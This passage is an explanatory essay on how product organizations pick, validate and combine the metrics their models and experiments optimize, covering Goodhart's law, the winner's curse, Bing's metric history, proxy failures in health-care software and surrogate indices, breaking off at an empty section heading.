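# How product organizations choose, review and retire the metrics their models optimize

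## What it means to optimize a metric

A metric is a number that a company computes from its product's records, such as clicks per visit, minutes watched or the share of users who return the next day. Optimizing a metric means repeatedly choosing among alternatives by that number and keeping whichever scores higher. Companies that run feeds, search engines, recommenders and chatbots want satisfied users and a business that still thrives in five years, but they cannot measure these directly, so they optimize metrics as substitutes.

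An app might rank its feed by predicted clicks. When a user opens the app, a model estimates the probability that the user will click on each post it could show. The app displays the posts in order of that probability, and the user's actual clicks become training data for the next version of the model. The company can optimize for clicks without believing they are the goal, because they are easy to record, arrive within seconds, and usually reflect interest.

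In 2011, YouTube learned that a click could look like a success even when the video disappointed the viewer, according to a post on its blog by Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building its recommender. In his example, a viewer searches for highlights of that year's Wimbledon and clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise footage of the match, but the video shows a person in a bedroom talking about it. The next two videos are the same. YouTube added watch time to its signals in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also flawed, because people stay up late watching things they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers for star ratings as well.

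### Where a metric exerts pressure

The phrase "platforms maximize clicks" can mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, distinguishes three ways a company can use a metric: as part of the ranking formula, to decide whether to ship a new feature, or as a goal for a team or the whole company. A company can use a different metric for each.

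The *model objective* is the number that training pushes a model to raise, or that a ranking system sorts by. Its counterpart in chatbots is a *reward signal*, a score for an answer in training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, Google's Martin Zinkevich advises engineers to start with an action they can observe and trace to something the system did, such as a click on a ranked link or a download. He warns against training a first model on whether the user came back the next day, because that depends on too much besides the one item on the screen. He thinks return visits are better kept for tests and launch decisions, so the gap between what the model raises and what the team cares about is deliberate from the start.

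The launch decision comes next and usually rests on an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users a changed product and compares them with users who keep the old one. Because users are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything except the change. The estimated effect is the metric's average in the group with the change minus its average in the other group. Some of that difference is always due to chance, because no two groups behave identically. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance difference. It shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so halving it takes four times as many people. Teams commonly accept a result when the difference exceeds about two standard errors, so roughly one in forty changes with no effect will still look like an improvement.

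*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting between three days and three months. If 10,000 of those experiments tested changes that had no effect, a false positive rate of one in forty would make about 250 of them look like wins.

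The measure that decides whether a tested change ships is the *decision metric*, which the industry calls the overall evaluation criterion, or OEC. *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) requires it to respond within the length of a test and describes it as "believed to causally impact long-term objectives". This definition does not require proof of the causal link. The measure closest to what the company wants in the long run, such as retention, is its *north star*. A north star often moves too slowly for a short test, so teams use a *proxy metric*, a quicker or more sensitive measure used in its place, or a *surrogate index*, a formula that predicts a long-run effect from short-run effects. They may add a *guardrail metric*, which a change need not improve but must not worsen beyond a set margin.

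In a story Zinkevich tells, an engineer adds a feature to a model that predicts app installs. The model's error falls, and the install rate rises in a live test. Then someone at the launch review notices that daily active users have dropped by 5%, and the team rejects the change. The blog post *Optimizing things* (2014) imagines a simpler case, in which a film recommender gets better at predicting star ratings but the product's metrics fall sharply once users have it. In both stories the model improved on its objective, and only a test on live users showed the problem.

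Launch decisions can also push a product toward a metric when no model is involved. StubHub, a ticket resale site, used to show buyers the full price, including fees, from the first page of listings. In August 2015, it ran a test in which half of its US visitors saw the fee (about 15% of the ticket price) only at checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) found that those visitors spent about 21% more and were 14.1% more likely to buy than visitors who saw the full price from the start. StubHub then moved the fee to checkout across the whole site. Only the fee's placement changed, but a company that picks page designs by revenue per visitor will pick this one. If it tests a few thousand such choices a year, its product will drift toward whatever raises revenue. The same holds for a chatbot company that tests new model versions on a share of its users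 and keeps the version that scores better.

Random assignment also needs careful checking, as the StubHub test shows. The late-fee group received 50.11% of users, which is too far from half to be chance in a test of several million. Blake and colleagues traced the surplus to two glitches. One put everyone who logged in during the first 30 minutes into that group, and the other put too many users with one combination of browser and operating system there. They dropped both sets of users from the main analysis.

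Test results are also used to adjust the ranking formula. YouTube's engineers wrote, in a passage quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017), that their ranking objective was "constantly being tuned based on live A/B testing results", though it generally remained a simple function of expected watch time. The metric used to decide launches can therefore also affect what the model optimizes.

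A *team target* is a number that managers tell a team to reach and use to judge it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such goals often run for 6 to 12 months, and the company may measure progress against a *holdout*, a group of users who don't receive a change, or a set of changes, for months or years. The target influences which ideas people build, before any test begins. Zinkevich observes that individuals tend to favor a single objective they can optimize directly, because it gives them a steady stream of launches. The team knows that daily users are on the manager's dashboard, but a ranking model doesn't have that information.

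### Goodhart's law and four ways a proxy fails

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a discussion of monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularized it a year later. Most people now know it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

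As a slogan, Goodhart's law is not much use to a product team, which has to have some target. The problem to watch for is *proxy divergence*, in which a metric keeps improving while the thing it stands for stalls or gets worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, each of which calls for a different remedy.

The relation between a metric and what it is meant to measure can fail at extreme values. Among ordinary posts, more engagement may well mean a better post, but a ranking system selects the posts with the highest scores, where that relation may no longer hold. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. Users called posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2 percent, "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more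 often. Publishers chasing reach could produce the same pattern, so the finding does not settle the cause. Data from ordinary posts may give no warning of this kind of failure, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates as harder to anticipate than simple noise.

Sometimes a metric correlates with the goal without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from chatbot training in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A scoring model may then learn to give credit for length, and training on its scores yields longer answers of the same quality. Sigerson and colleagues relay a product example. Past experiments show that changes which raise engagement at 7 days also raise it at 60 days, so a team sends a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise 7-day engagement, but the reason it used to predict 60-day engagement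 no longer holds.

People whose aims differ from the organization's can also learn what a metric rewards and deliberately game it. YouTube video makers known as the "Reply Girls" copied the tags of popular videos and used cleavage to attract clicks. Goodrow told WNYC Studios about other uploaders who put a boxing knockout in the thumbnail of a video that contained only talk. YouTube responded by favoring videos that people watched over videos they only clicked on. Goodrow said this change had been in progress since the year before and was not just a reaction to the gaming.

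These mechanisms can be hard to tell apart. The charts look the same whether a team sends its weekly notification because it believes this builds a habit, which is a causal mistake, or because its bonus depends on 7-day engagement, which is gaming.

The remaining mechanism is that selecting for high scores on a proxy also selects for noise in the proxy. This always happens, even when everyone acts in good faith and the world doesn't change, because no proxy matches its goal exactly.

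### The best of 100 changes

Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model sets the metric equal to the goal plus random noise. Suppose a company has 100 candidate changes. Their true values V come from a standard normal distribution, so the average change is worth 0 and nearly all are worth between −3 and 3. Testing each change gives only a proxy reading M = V + X, where X is independent noise with the same spread. The company ships the change with the highest M.

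Each reading is the sum of a change's true effect, V, and noise, X, so the readings have variance 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the highest reading averages about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. V and X have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given reading. The change with the highest reading therefore has a true effect of about 1.8 on average, and the rest of its reading is noise. Each reading is an unbiased estimate before selection, but the largest of the 100 overestimates the true effect on average.

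Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several ways to measure it, which give different answers here. The winner's reading exceeds its own true value by about 1.8. It exceeds the value of the truly best change among the 100, which averages 2.5, by only about 1. The winner's true value is also about 1.8, so the company loses roughly 0.7 by using the proxy to choose instead of picking the best change.

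The share of a measured effect that is real, on average, equals the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the measured effects. This share can be small in a mature product, where most ideas do very little. If the standard deviation of the true effects is a third of the noise's, the share is one tenth. The best of 100 changes then shows an effect of about 2.6 noise standard deviations but delivers only about 0.26. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) notes that companies also add up the measured effects of a year's launches to decide where to invest. Because launches are chosen for their high measured effects, this total tends to overstate the real gain. Rerunning the tests would remove the bias but is impractical at scale. A more practical fix is to shrink each measured effect toward what past experience makes plausible, which in this example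 means cutting it to a tenth.

This problem is fairly benign because the company still makes progress, though it overstates how much. The change with the highest reading is still the best choice, and testing more candidates still helps.

That comfort depends on X being mere measurement error. Suppose instead that X is a real effect on the metric which the company obtains at its users' expense, as with a fee that buyers notice too late, and that each point of X costs users some number of points. (A negative X is then a kindness to users that the metric scores as a loss.) The readings do not change, and neither does the winner. What users get does:

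| Candidates tested | Winner's proxy reading | Users' gain if X is only error | If each point of X costs users 1 point | If each point of X costs users 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0 | −2.7 |

In the last column, a company that tests more ideas does more damage, while its metric keeps improving. Repeating the test doesn't prevent this, because only a score raised by luck falls the second time. A harmful change that scored 3.5 will score about 3.5 again, and shrinking the estimate would only hide a real gain in the metric.

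In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimizing the metric is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between metric and goal, with long tails favoring harm. For a product team, the danger is a rare change that raises the metric enormously in a way that harms the goal, because it will rank above every modest improvement.

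For example, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent, and the settlement provides $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. A count of new subscriptions rises by the same amount whether or not the customer wanted to enroll.

A slower metric can also miss the harm. At StubHub, showing the fee late made prices hard to compare and led people to spend more than they otherwise would have. Yet among visitors who bought a ticket during the test, those who saw the fee late were 3.3% less likely to have abandoned the site within twelve months. Blake and colleagues urge caution with that figure, since a first purchase also teaches people that the site is fast and reliable. Still, checking retention before hiding the fees permanently would have given StubHub no reason to stop.

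## How companies choose the metric that decides

At StubHub, a year of retention data would not have revealed the problem with a fee that buyers noticed too late, so replacing a fast metric with a slow one is not enough. Someone has to work out which numbers would move if a change hurt users, and then get the company to act on them. This takes roughly five steps. The company names its goal, lists measures that might reflect it, tests them, combines or ranks the ones that pass, and gets the people whose work the resulting metric will be used to judge to agree on it.

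Microsoft's staff have published an unusual amount about how they chose their deciding metric, mainly for the search engine Bing, though much of it comes from people who built the system they describe.

### What the metric has to do

Neither the share price nor a long survey about every product change is a workable measure of user satisfaction, according to *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric*, a guide by Microsoft's experimentation team. The share price hardly reacts to a small change, and nobody can observe what the price would have been without it. The surveys would annoy users, cost too much and reach only the people willing to answer.

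A usable decision metric must be measurable within the length of a test. Many companies watch the share of users who are active each month, but a test would have to run for months to measure it, so Microsoft suggests days active per user or sessions per user instead. The metric also needs a causal link to the goal, which is hard to establish. *What Matters in a Measure* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2024) describes how Netflix once tried deep learning in its recommender, with clicks as the model objective. The system predicted clicks well but did not improve subscriber retention.

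Then the metric has to be sensitive, meaning that it reacts to changes of the size that teams really make. Deng and Shi (2016), in *Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments*, treat this as one of two fundamental qualities of a decision metric. Microsoft's *Beyond Power Analysis* explains how they break it down:

P(detecting an effect) = P(the change really moves the metric) × P(the test picks up the movement)

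A company can raise the probability that a test detects a change in the metric by adding users. With n users in each group, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a relative change of 4 × CV/√n, where CV is the metric's standard deviation divided by its mean. Detecting a 0.3% change takes about 1.8 million users per group if the CV is 1, and four times as many if the CV is 2. But adding users doesn't make it more likely that a better product will change the metric. Spotify's lesson for experimenters, *Feasibility and sensitivity*, gives the example of a redesigned playlist creator. Most listeners never make a playlist, so a metric averaged over all of them may stay flat even if the redesign is perfect. The share of people who finish a playlist after starting one is much more likely to change.

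The team behind Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat and calling app, evaluated a metric called Time in App. They calculated that a one-week test on all users could detect a 0.3% change, which they considered achievable. But when they checked the metric against past tests that had promising effects on chats or calls, it had missed nearly all of them. They replaced it with the logarithm of time in the app, calculated after capping very high values.

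That repair also changed what the metric rewards. With the usual formula, log(1 + minutes), a user who goes from 10 minutes to 20 adds about 0.65 to the total, while a user who goes from 500 to 510 adds about 0.02. Ten more minutes from the light user now count over thirty times as much as ten more from the heavy user. This may be closer to what a chat app should optimize for, but the team chose it to make the metric more sensitive.

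Deng and Shi's other fundamental quality is directionality, which means that people can tell whether a rise in the metric is good or bad. Ratios often lack it. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which Microsoft moved a block of links on the MSN home page from near the bottom to a higher position. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but its click-through rate fell by 40% because the number of times users saw it rose by 200%. Dmitriev and colleagues count the test as a success because revenue rose while clicks across the whole page stayed flat, though neither number shows that readers were better off. Even a measure of search quality can move the wrong way. Thomas and colleagues have seen scores fall as a search engine improved, because people who trusted it more began to try harder queries.

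These requirements conflict. On a search page, it is hard to increase total clicks but easy to shift clicks from one area to another, which makes the click rate of a single feature both sensitive and easy to game. The team that owns the feature will be tempted to report a success when it has only taken clicks from other parts of the page. Revenue and long-term retention are closer to the goal, but they tend to be noisy or slow. Clarity can also conflict with accuracy. Thomas and colleagues recommend simpler metrics even when they are somewhat less accurate, because engineers can't fix a system if they don't understand why its score fell.

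### The Bing bug

The most useful test of a candidate metric may be whether a company could raise it by doing something obviously bad. Bing did this by accident. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012) that Bing's top executives had two main long-term goals, revenue per search and query share. Query share is Bing's portion of the distinct queries people send to search engines in a month. Many projects had incentives to raise these figures.

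A bug in an experiment gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%, so the bug looked like a major improvement by the executives' measures. People had to search again when they didn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked better next to the bad results.

Kohavi and colleagues found the way out by splitting the number of queries into factors. For a group of users in a test,

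queries per user = queries per session × sessions per user

where a session starts with a query and ends when the user has done nothing on the search engine for 30 minutes. (Their full version also includes the number of users per month, but the experimenter decides how many users go into each group, so no test can show an effect on that.)

Suppose someone visits a search engine ten times a month and types two queries each time, for a total of 20. A bug that makes them type 2.2 queries per visit raises the total to 22, a gain of 10%. If they get fed up and visit only eight times, the total falls to 17.6, 12% below where it started. The extra queries appear on the first day, but the lost visits may take months to show up, so a two-week test would record only the gain.

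A search engine should aim for fewer queries per session and more sessions per user. People who find an answer quickly type fewer queries, but so do people who give up, so Bing could treat a drop in queries per session as an improvement only if users still completed their tasks. Sessions per user is easier to interpret, since satisfied people have a reason to come back, and it became a key component of Bing's decision metric. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks, but a search engine has no good way to tell where one task ends and another begins. They still wanted revenue to grow, provided it did not come at the expense of measures like sessions per user.

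The argument against queries as a metric is convincing, but the case for sessions is less direct because it rests on a plausible assumption about how satisfied people behave. Four years later, Bing could check how the metric performed.

### Scoring metrics on old experiments

*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Bing tested metrics against past experiments. Staff collected more than 100 experiments that they considered informative, including some with known bugs that had hurt users and some on which the existing metrics had failed. They labeled each experiment positive or negative according to whether the change gave users a better experience. Anyone proposing a metric could then compute it on all these experiments and see how often it matched the labels.

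A panel of analysts labeled the experiments by going through each one with its owner. They looked at user studies and feedback as well as the metrics, since labels based only on existing metrics would favor those metrics over any replacement. The process was slow and expensive. Dmitriev and Wu rejected the simpler method of checking whether Bing shipped the change, because Bing ran some tests purely to learn about users, and shipped some changes that had no effect on users or were steps toward something else.

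The score for a metric was

label agreement = max(N⁺, N⁻) / N

where N is the number of experiments, N⁺ is the number in which the metric moved significantly in the direction of the label, and N⁻ is the number in which it moved significantly in the opposite direction. The formula takes the larger of the two because for some metrics, such as page loading time, lower is better. An experiment in which the metric did not move significantly adds nothing to the score.

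Scoring a metric by the share of all experiments in which it moves in the right direction gives a lot of weight to sensitivity. A metric that moves in 40 of 100 experiments and is right in 36 of them would score 0.36, while one that moves in only 10 but is right every time would score 0.10. Dmitriev and Wu also tried subtracting a penalty for wrong movements, but in this example each wrong movement would have to count more than 6.5 times as much as a right one for the second metric to score higher. They mostly left the penalty out. In their experience, wrong movements usually had known causes, and analysts could spot them from other metrics.

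Queries per user, queries per session and the click rate on ads all matched the labels better when a decrease was counted as an improvement. This supports the lesson of the bug with evidence from many experiments instead of one. Checking the metrics against the labels would have shown Bing's executives that query counts were a bad way to judge a test.

Sessions per user, the metric that had replaced them, got the lowest agreement score of the common metrics Dmitriev and Wu compared. They still considered its connection to user value excellent in principle, but it almost never moved. If people's need for web search is constant, they can visit Bing more only by visiting a rival less, and few change that habit within a few weeks. The click rate on ordinary web results was the best of the simple metrics. Bing's own measures of search success did better, but the company keeps their definitions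 secret.

The metric with the best argument behind it was nearly useless for identifying the better variant. Microsoft later advised keeping such metrics as guardrails, because in a mature product they are hard to improve but can easily get worse. It recommended judging success by a metric that changes more often.

The test also showed which details of a metric matter. Bing had been measuring effort by the time until a user's first click. Dmitriev and Wu compared this with the time until the first click after which the user stayed away from Bing for at least 30 seconds. The second metric had almost twice the sensitivity and three times the label agreement. In two experiments the metrics moved significantly in opposite directions, and the second metric was right both times. Changing the 30-second threshold to 15 or 60 seconds made very little difference. The test took a day or two, while a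 debate over the threshold could easily have taken weeks.

Wayfair, the online furniture retailer, also compares candidate metrics on sensitivity and on how well they align with the business. A company without labeled experiments can at least compare how often each candidate moves across its past tests. With the usual significance cutoff, false alarms can make a metric appear to move in up to 5% of tests, so a gap of five percentage points or less is weak evidence that one metric is more sensitive than another. This comparison measures only sensitivity, so it would not have revealed that queries per user moved in the wrong direction.

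### When the old judgments are wrong

Mistakes in the panel's labels make the metrics' scores less reliable, and the damage depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the panel mislabeled 10 of 100 experiments at random. A perfect metric that moved every time would score 0.90. A metric that moved every time and was right in 80% of cases, with errors unrelated to the panel's, would match the label when both were right or both were wrong, so it would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Both scores understate the metrics' accuracy, but the better metric still scores higher. In general, if the panel is wrong a fraction e of the time and an imperfect metric is right a fraction a of the time, the perfect metric leads by (1 − a)(1 − 2e), which is positive as long as the panel is right more than half the time.

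The result changes if the metric and the panel make the same mistakes. Suppose the 10 mislabeled experiments all made headlines more tempting. Users clicked more and gave good feedback, so the panel approved the changes, but after a year users trusted the site less. A click metric that makes the same 10 mistakes can score 1.00, while the metric that was right about all 100 experiments still scores 0.90. The exam then ranks the worse metric higher, and adding more experiments mislabeled in the same way would not help.

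Bing's panel tried to avoid this by looking at evidence beyond the metrics, but user studies and feedback from around the time of a test can't reveal harm that takes a year to appear. Dmitriev and Wu warn that people chose the "interesting" experiments by hand, and that any bias in the set can lead to wrong conclusions. They advise analysts to repeat the evaluation on a random sample of recent tests. This shows whether a metric is as sensitive on ordinary experiments as on the chosen ones, but the sample has no labels, so it can't expose a mistaken label.

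Microsoft tells its teams to investigate when a metric moves significantly against a label, then correct the label if it was wrong or consider another metric if the metric was wrong. This is sensible, but a team that rechecks only the cases where its favorite metric disagreed with the label will see agreement rise without the metric getting any better. Rechecking some of the cases where the two agreed would be safer, ideally with data that arrived after the original decision.

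Bing's newer process for its offline metrics, which score search results using human ratings instead of live behavior, also tests them against labels from people judging their own searches. Thomas and colleagues report that some labels come from employees during their normal work, some from contractors who go back through their search history, and some from a feedback button on the results page. The person who typed the query knows what they were looking for, while a panel of raters has to guess. Bing's staff also express company policy through what they include in the set, for instance by adding spam pages to make sure that a new metric can recognize them. The test therefore measures how well a metric agrees with both Bing's and its users' ideas of a good search engine.

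### Combining metrics and getting people to agree

Even after testing, a company usually has several metrics that each measure part of the goal. Most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds for each experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to ship. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it ideal to use just one, which can be a combination of others. In a 2020 chapter, Kohavi and colleagues also favor combining metrics, and say that the formula often takes several rounds of adjustment. Thomas and colleagues disagree, because they found at Bing that it was better to manage the tensions between several metrics than to rely on a single number that nobody can interpret.

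Combining metrics into a single number settles disputes and stops a team from searching through its metrics after a test for one that went up. But the company then has to decide how much of a gain in one metric makes up for a loss in another. Suppose Bing had added ten times the percentage change in sessions per user to the percentage change in revenue per user. Even with that much weight on sessions, the bug that raised revenue by 30% would have passed unless sessions fell by more than 3%, and sessions barely change in a short test. With separate metrics, someone at least has to explain why revenue jumped while the search results got worse.

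Netflix's messages to its members show how hard it can be to set such an exchange rate. *The Lifecycle of Developing Overall Evaluation Criterion in AB Testing* (2022) uses them as its case study of combining several key metrics into one. The same problem arises in the model that decides how many messages to send. sysdesign-wiki's *Thinking Fast & Slow for a Personalized Notification System* (2026), which summarizes a post by Netflix engineers, reports that the company's earlier system chose notifications by how people reacted right after each one. That system did not account for the fatigue that builds up over weeks and leads people to turn notifications off.

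The new system has one model that sets a weekly plan for each member, choosing among about 100 combinations of push notifications and emails, and another that picks the individual messages. The planning model chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ (weight × predicted reward) − cost of the messages

where the rewards include signs of engagement and, on the negative side, signs of fatigue and opting out. At first sight the cost term looks unnecessary, because the formula already counts opt-outs. But members opt out so rarely that the data contain too little negative feedback, and without an added cost the model would always send. Netflix got its largest improvement in production metrics so far from the new system, especially among people who watch infrequently. The size of the cost still has to come from somewhere other than members' complaints, and presumably that means someone's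 judgment. A harm that is rare in the data will look cheap to any formula that learns only from the data.

The last step is getting people to agree on the metric, but they can become too committed to it. Around 2010, the part of Microsoft that included Bing was losing about $2 billion a year. Bing measured search quality by nDCG, which scores a ranked list higher when the pages human raters prefer are nearer the top. According to an account that Thomas and colleagues heard from a colleague, everyone up to the board was committed to this number. For the query "mahjong", raters followed Bing's guidelines and preferred the Wikipedia article, but most searchers wanted to play the game, and they overwhelmingly clicked on a site that let them.

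This was difficult to fix because an engineer who gave searchers what they wanted would have lowered the query's nDCG score. nDCG is calculated by dividing each page's rating by log₂(position + 1), adding up the results, and dividing the sum by the highest total that any order could achieve. If raters gave Wikipedia a 3 and the game a 2, putting Wikipedia first scores 1.00, while putting the game first, as searchers wanted, scores about 0.91, or 9% lower.

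The raters had followed the guidelines correctly, and examples like this were fairly easy to find. Thomas and colleagues say the hard part was getting people to accept a loss on the metric that mattered most and look at others as well, a problem they call lock-in. Bing's checklist for new offline metrics now covers how a metric will interact with the team's incentives, as well as its cost, speed, day-to-day stability and whether the company should measure it at all.

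### Choosing what is easy to record

These methods can only compare candidates that somebody has listed, and people tend to list what their company already records. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One of the team's projects was for a business that sold car dealers the details of people who needed a loan but had poor or limited credit. The business wanted to offer dealers better leads, so the team had to turn that goal into something a model could predict. It considered whether a dealer would be willing to finance the person, but settled on whether the person's credit score was above 500 because that was easier to work with.

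Each step was reasonable, but the team ended up with a different product. A model that matches borrowers with a dealer who will lend to them could help someone with a score of 480, while a model that predicts credit scores marks that person as a bad lead. Passi and Barocas found that the team's definition of the problem was "negotiated and elastic", and that people rarely discussed its ethical side while settling it. An audit of the finished model's accuracy would not uncover this change, because the team made the decision before it had a model.

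The best-known measurement of the harm such a choice can do comes from health care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for people with the greatest health needs. The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, using insurance claims but not race. Costs appear in every claims record, and sicker people usually cost more.

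The study compared the software's scores with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the program automatically. At that cutoff, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients generated roughly $1,800 less in costs per year than equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software ranked them as less in need.

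To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data and changed only what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. A more widely quoted increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that kept the original scores and replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. That would make the true gap larger, if anything.

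Academic researchers found the fault, not the software's manufacturer. They could do so because they had the predictions, the inputs and a separate record of what the predictions were supposed to stand for, which outsiders seldom get. The manufacturer then confirmed the result on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it used existing data to try a label that combined health with cost. This cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%.

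## Predicting long-run results from short experiments

The researchers who audited the health-care software had records of how sick the patients really were, but a product team deciding on a launch has no equivalent because the outcome it cares about hasn't happened yet. Sigerson and colleagues describe the standard case, in which a company has seven days of clicks, likes and return visits from a test of a new ranking algorithm and wants to know how the change will affect daily users at six months.

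Short experiments can miss effects that build slowly or are too small to detect. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final level exponentially, a one-week test shows about 15% of it (1 − 2^(−7/30)) and a two-week test about 28%. A subscription service can measure retention by the end of a test, but Chou (2026) points out in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* that most product changes affect retention so little that only a very large test could detect the effect.

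The most direct way to measure long-run results is to run a larger or longer test, and *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) recommends trying that before building any proxy. But long tests delay launches and use up traffic that other teams need, so companies usually have to predict. They can extrapolate from an early measurement of the outcome itself, from the histories of individual users, or from the results of past experiments.

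### An early reading of the outcome

The simplest prediction uses the north star metric itself, measured early. If daily users rise by 0.1% in two weeks, and past effects typically tripled by six months, the company forecasts a rise of 0.3%. The industry calls this an autosurrogate. It assumes the new change's effect will grow or fade at the usual rate.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied 200 Netflix tests of personalization algorithms, with 1,098 variants in total. They fitted a linear formula that predicts a member's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days. Decisions based on this formula matched those based on the full 63 days about 95% of the time.

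High agreement with the 63-day decisions was easy to reach because most variants have no detectable effect. A company that never shipped anything would have matched those decisions about 90% of the time. The formula found only 65% of the variants that would have shipped based on the 63-day results, and 79% of the variants it picked were among them. Together with the agreement rate, these figures imply that about 96 of every 1,000 variants would have shipped at 63 days. The formula would have shipped 62 of those and about 17 others. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, so the formula's input contains part of what it predicts. However, the formula never picked a variant that had significantly lowered the metric by day 63.

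Zhang and colleagues argue that the speed of shorter tests makes up for the winners they miss. A company that finds 65% of winners needs to run about 1.5 times as many tests for the same gain, and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. This works if the company has enough equally good ideas to test and their gains add up.

Some outcomes can't be usefully measured early. For example, people book travel too rarely for a short test to show much. When engagement and revenue trade off against each other, early revenue can be a poor guide to later revenue.

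### Learning from users' histories

A company can instead build a surrogate index. It uses data on users it has followed for a long time to fit a formula that predicts the long-run outcome from short-run behavior. A week or two into a new test, it applies the formula to every user. The predicted effect is the average prediction in the group with the change minus the average in the other group. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues formalized the method, and *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) calls it the modern standard.

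Suppose half of a video service's subscribers have plenty of free time. They watch 10 hours a week, and 90% of them renew. The other half watch 2 hours a week, and 70% renew. A formula fitted to these histories associates each extra weekly hour with (90 − 70)/(10 − 2) = 2.5 percentage points more renewals. The service then starts playing the next episode automatically, and everyone watches one more hour a week. The formula predicts that renewals will rise by 2.5 points, but autoplay gives nobody more free time, so the true effect may be zero. If autoplay also irritates enough people to lower renewals by one percentage point, the company will count a change that loses subscribers as a success.

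Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The change raises a short-run measure that is positively related to the long-run outcome, yet it lowers the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden influences such as free time can distort the index even when the whole long-run effect passes through short-run behavior. If an extra hour actually added half a point of renewals, the formula above would still predict 2.5.

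*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions that make the method valid. The first is that the new test must assign users at random, as an A/B test does. The second is *surrogacy*, which means that once the company knows a user's short-run behavior, also knowing the user's test group must not improve the prediction of the long-run outcome. The third is *comparability*, which means that the same short-run behavior must predict the same long-run outcome in the historical data as in the new test.

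*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies these conditions to price discounts for subscribers. Surrogacy means that a discount affects later retention only through things the company has already observed, such as how much content people consume and how much they pay in the short run. A subscriber who uses the service as much as ever and then cancels when the discount runs out would violate surrogacy. Almost any permanent change, such as a new ranking algorithm, would also violate it, because the change keeps affecting people after the test ends. Comparability can fail because the historical data come from another season or another mix of users.

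Hartog and colleagues checked these conditions on 196 experiments at DoorDash, the delivery company. If both held and the relationships were linear, the formula linking early outcomes to late ones should also link early treatment effects to late ones. They rejected this hypothesis (p = 0.000023). Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at Pandora, the music service, on how many ads listeners hear. Observational estimates in that case were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

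Estimates from a surrogate index can also look more certain than they should. The index's predictions vary less from user to user than real outcomes do, especially when short-run behavior is a poor predictor of who stays. This shrinks the standard error, which also doesn't reflect the possibility that the formula is wrong.

Even so, a biased index can lead to good decisions. For example, an index that doubles every effect still gives each one the correct sign. Two organizations told Sigerson and colleagues that effects on their indices closely tracked long-run effects, but most companies have run too few long experiments to detect an index that fails to track them.

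### Learning from past experiments

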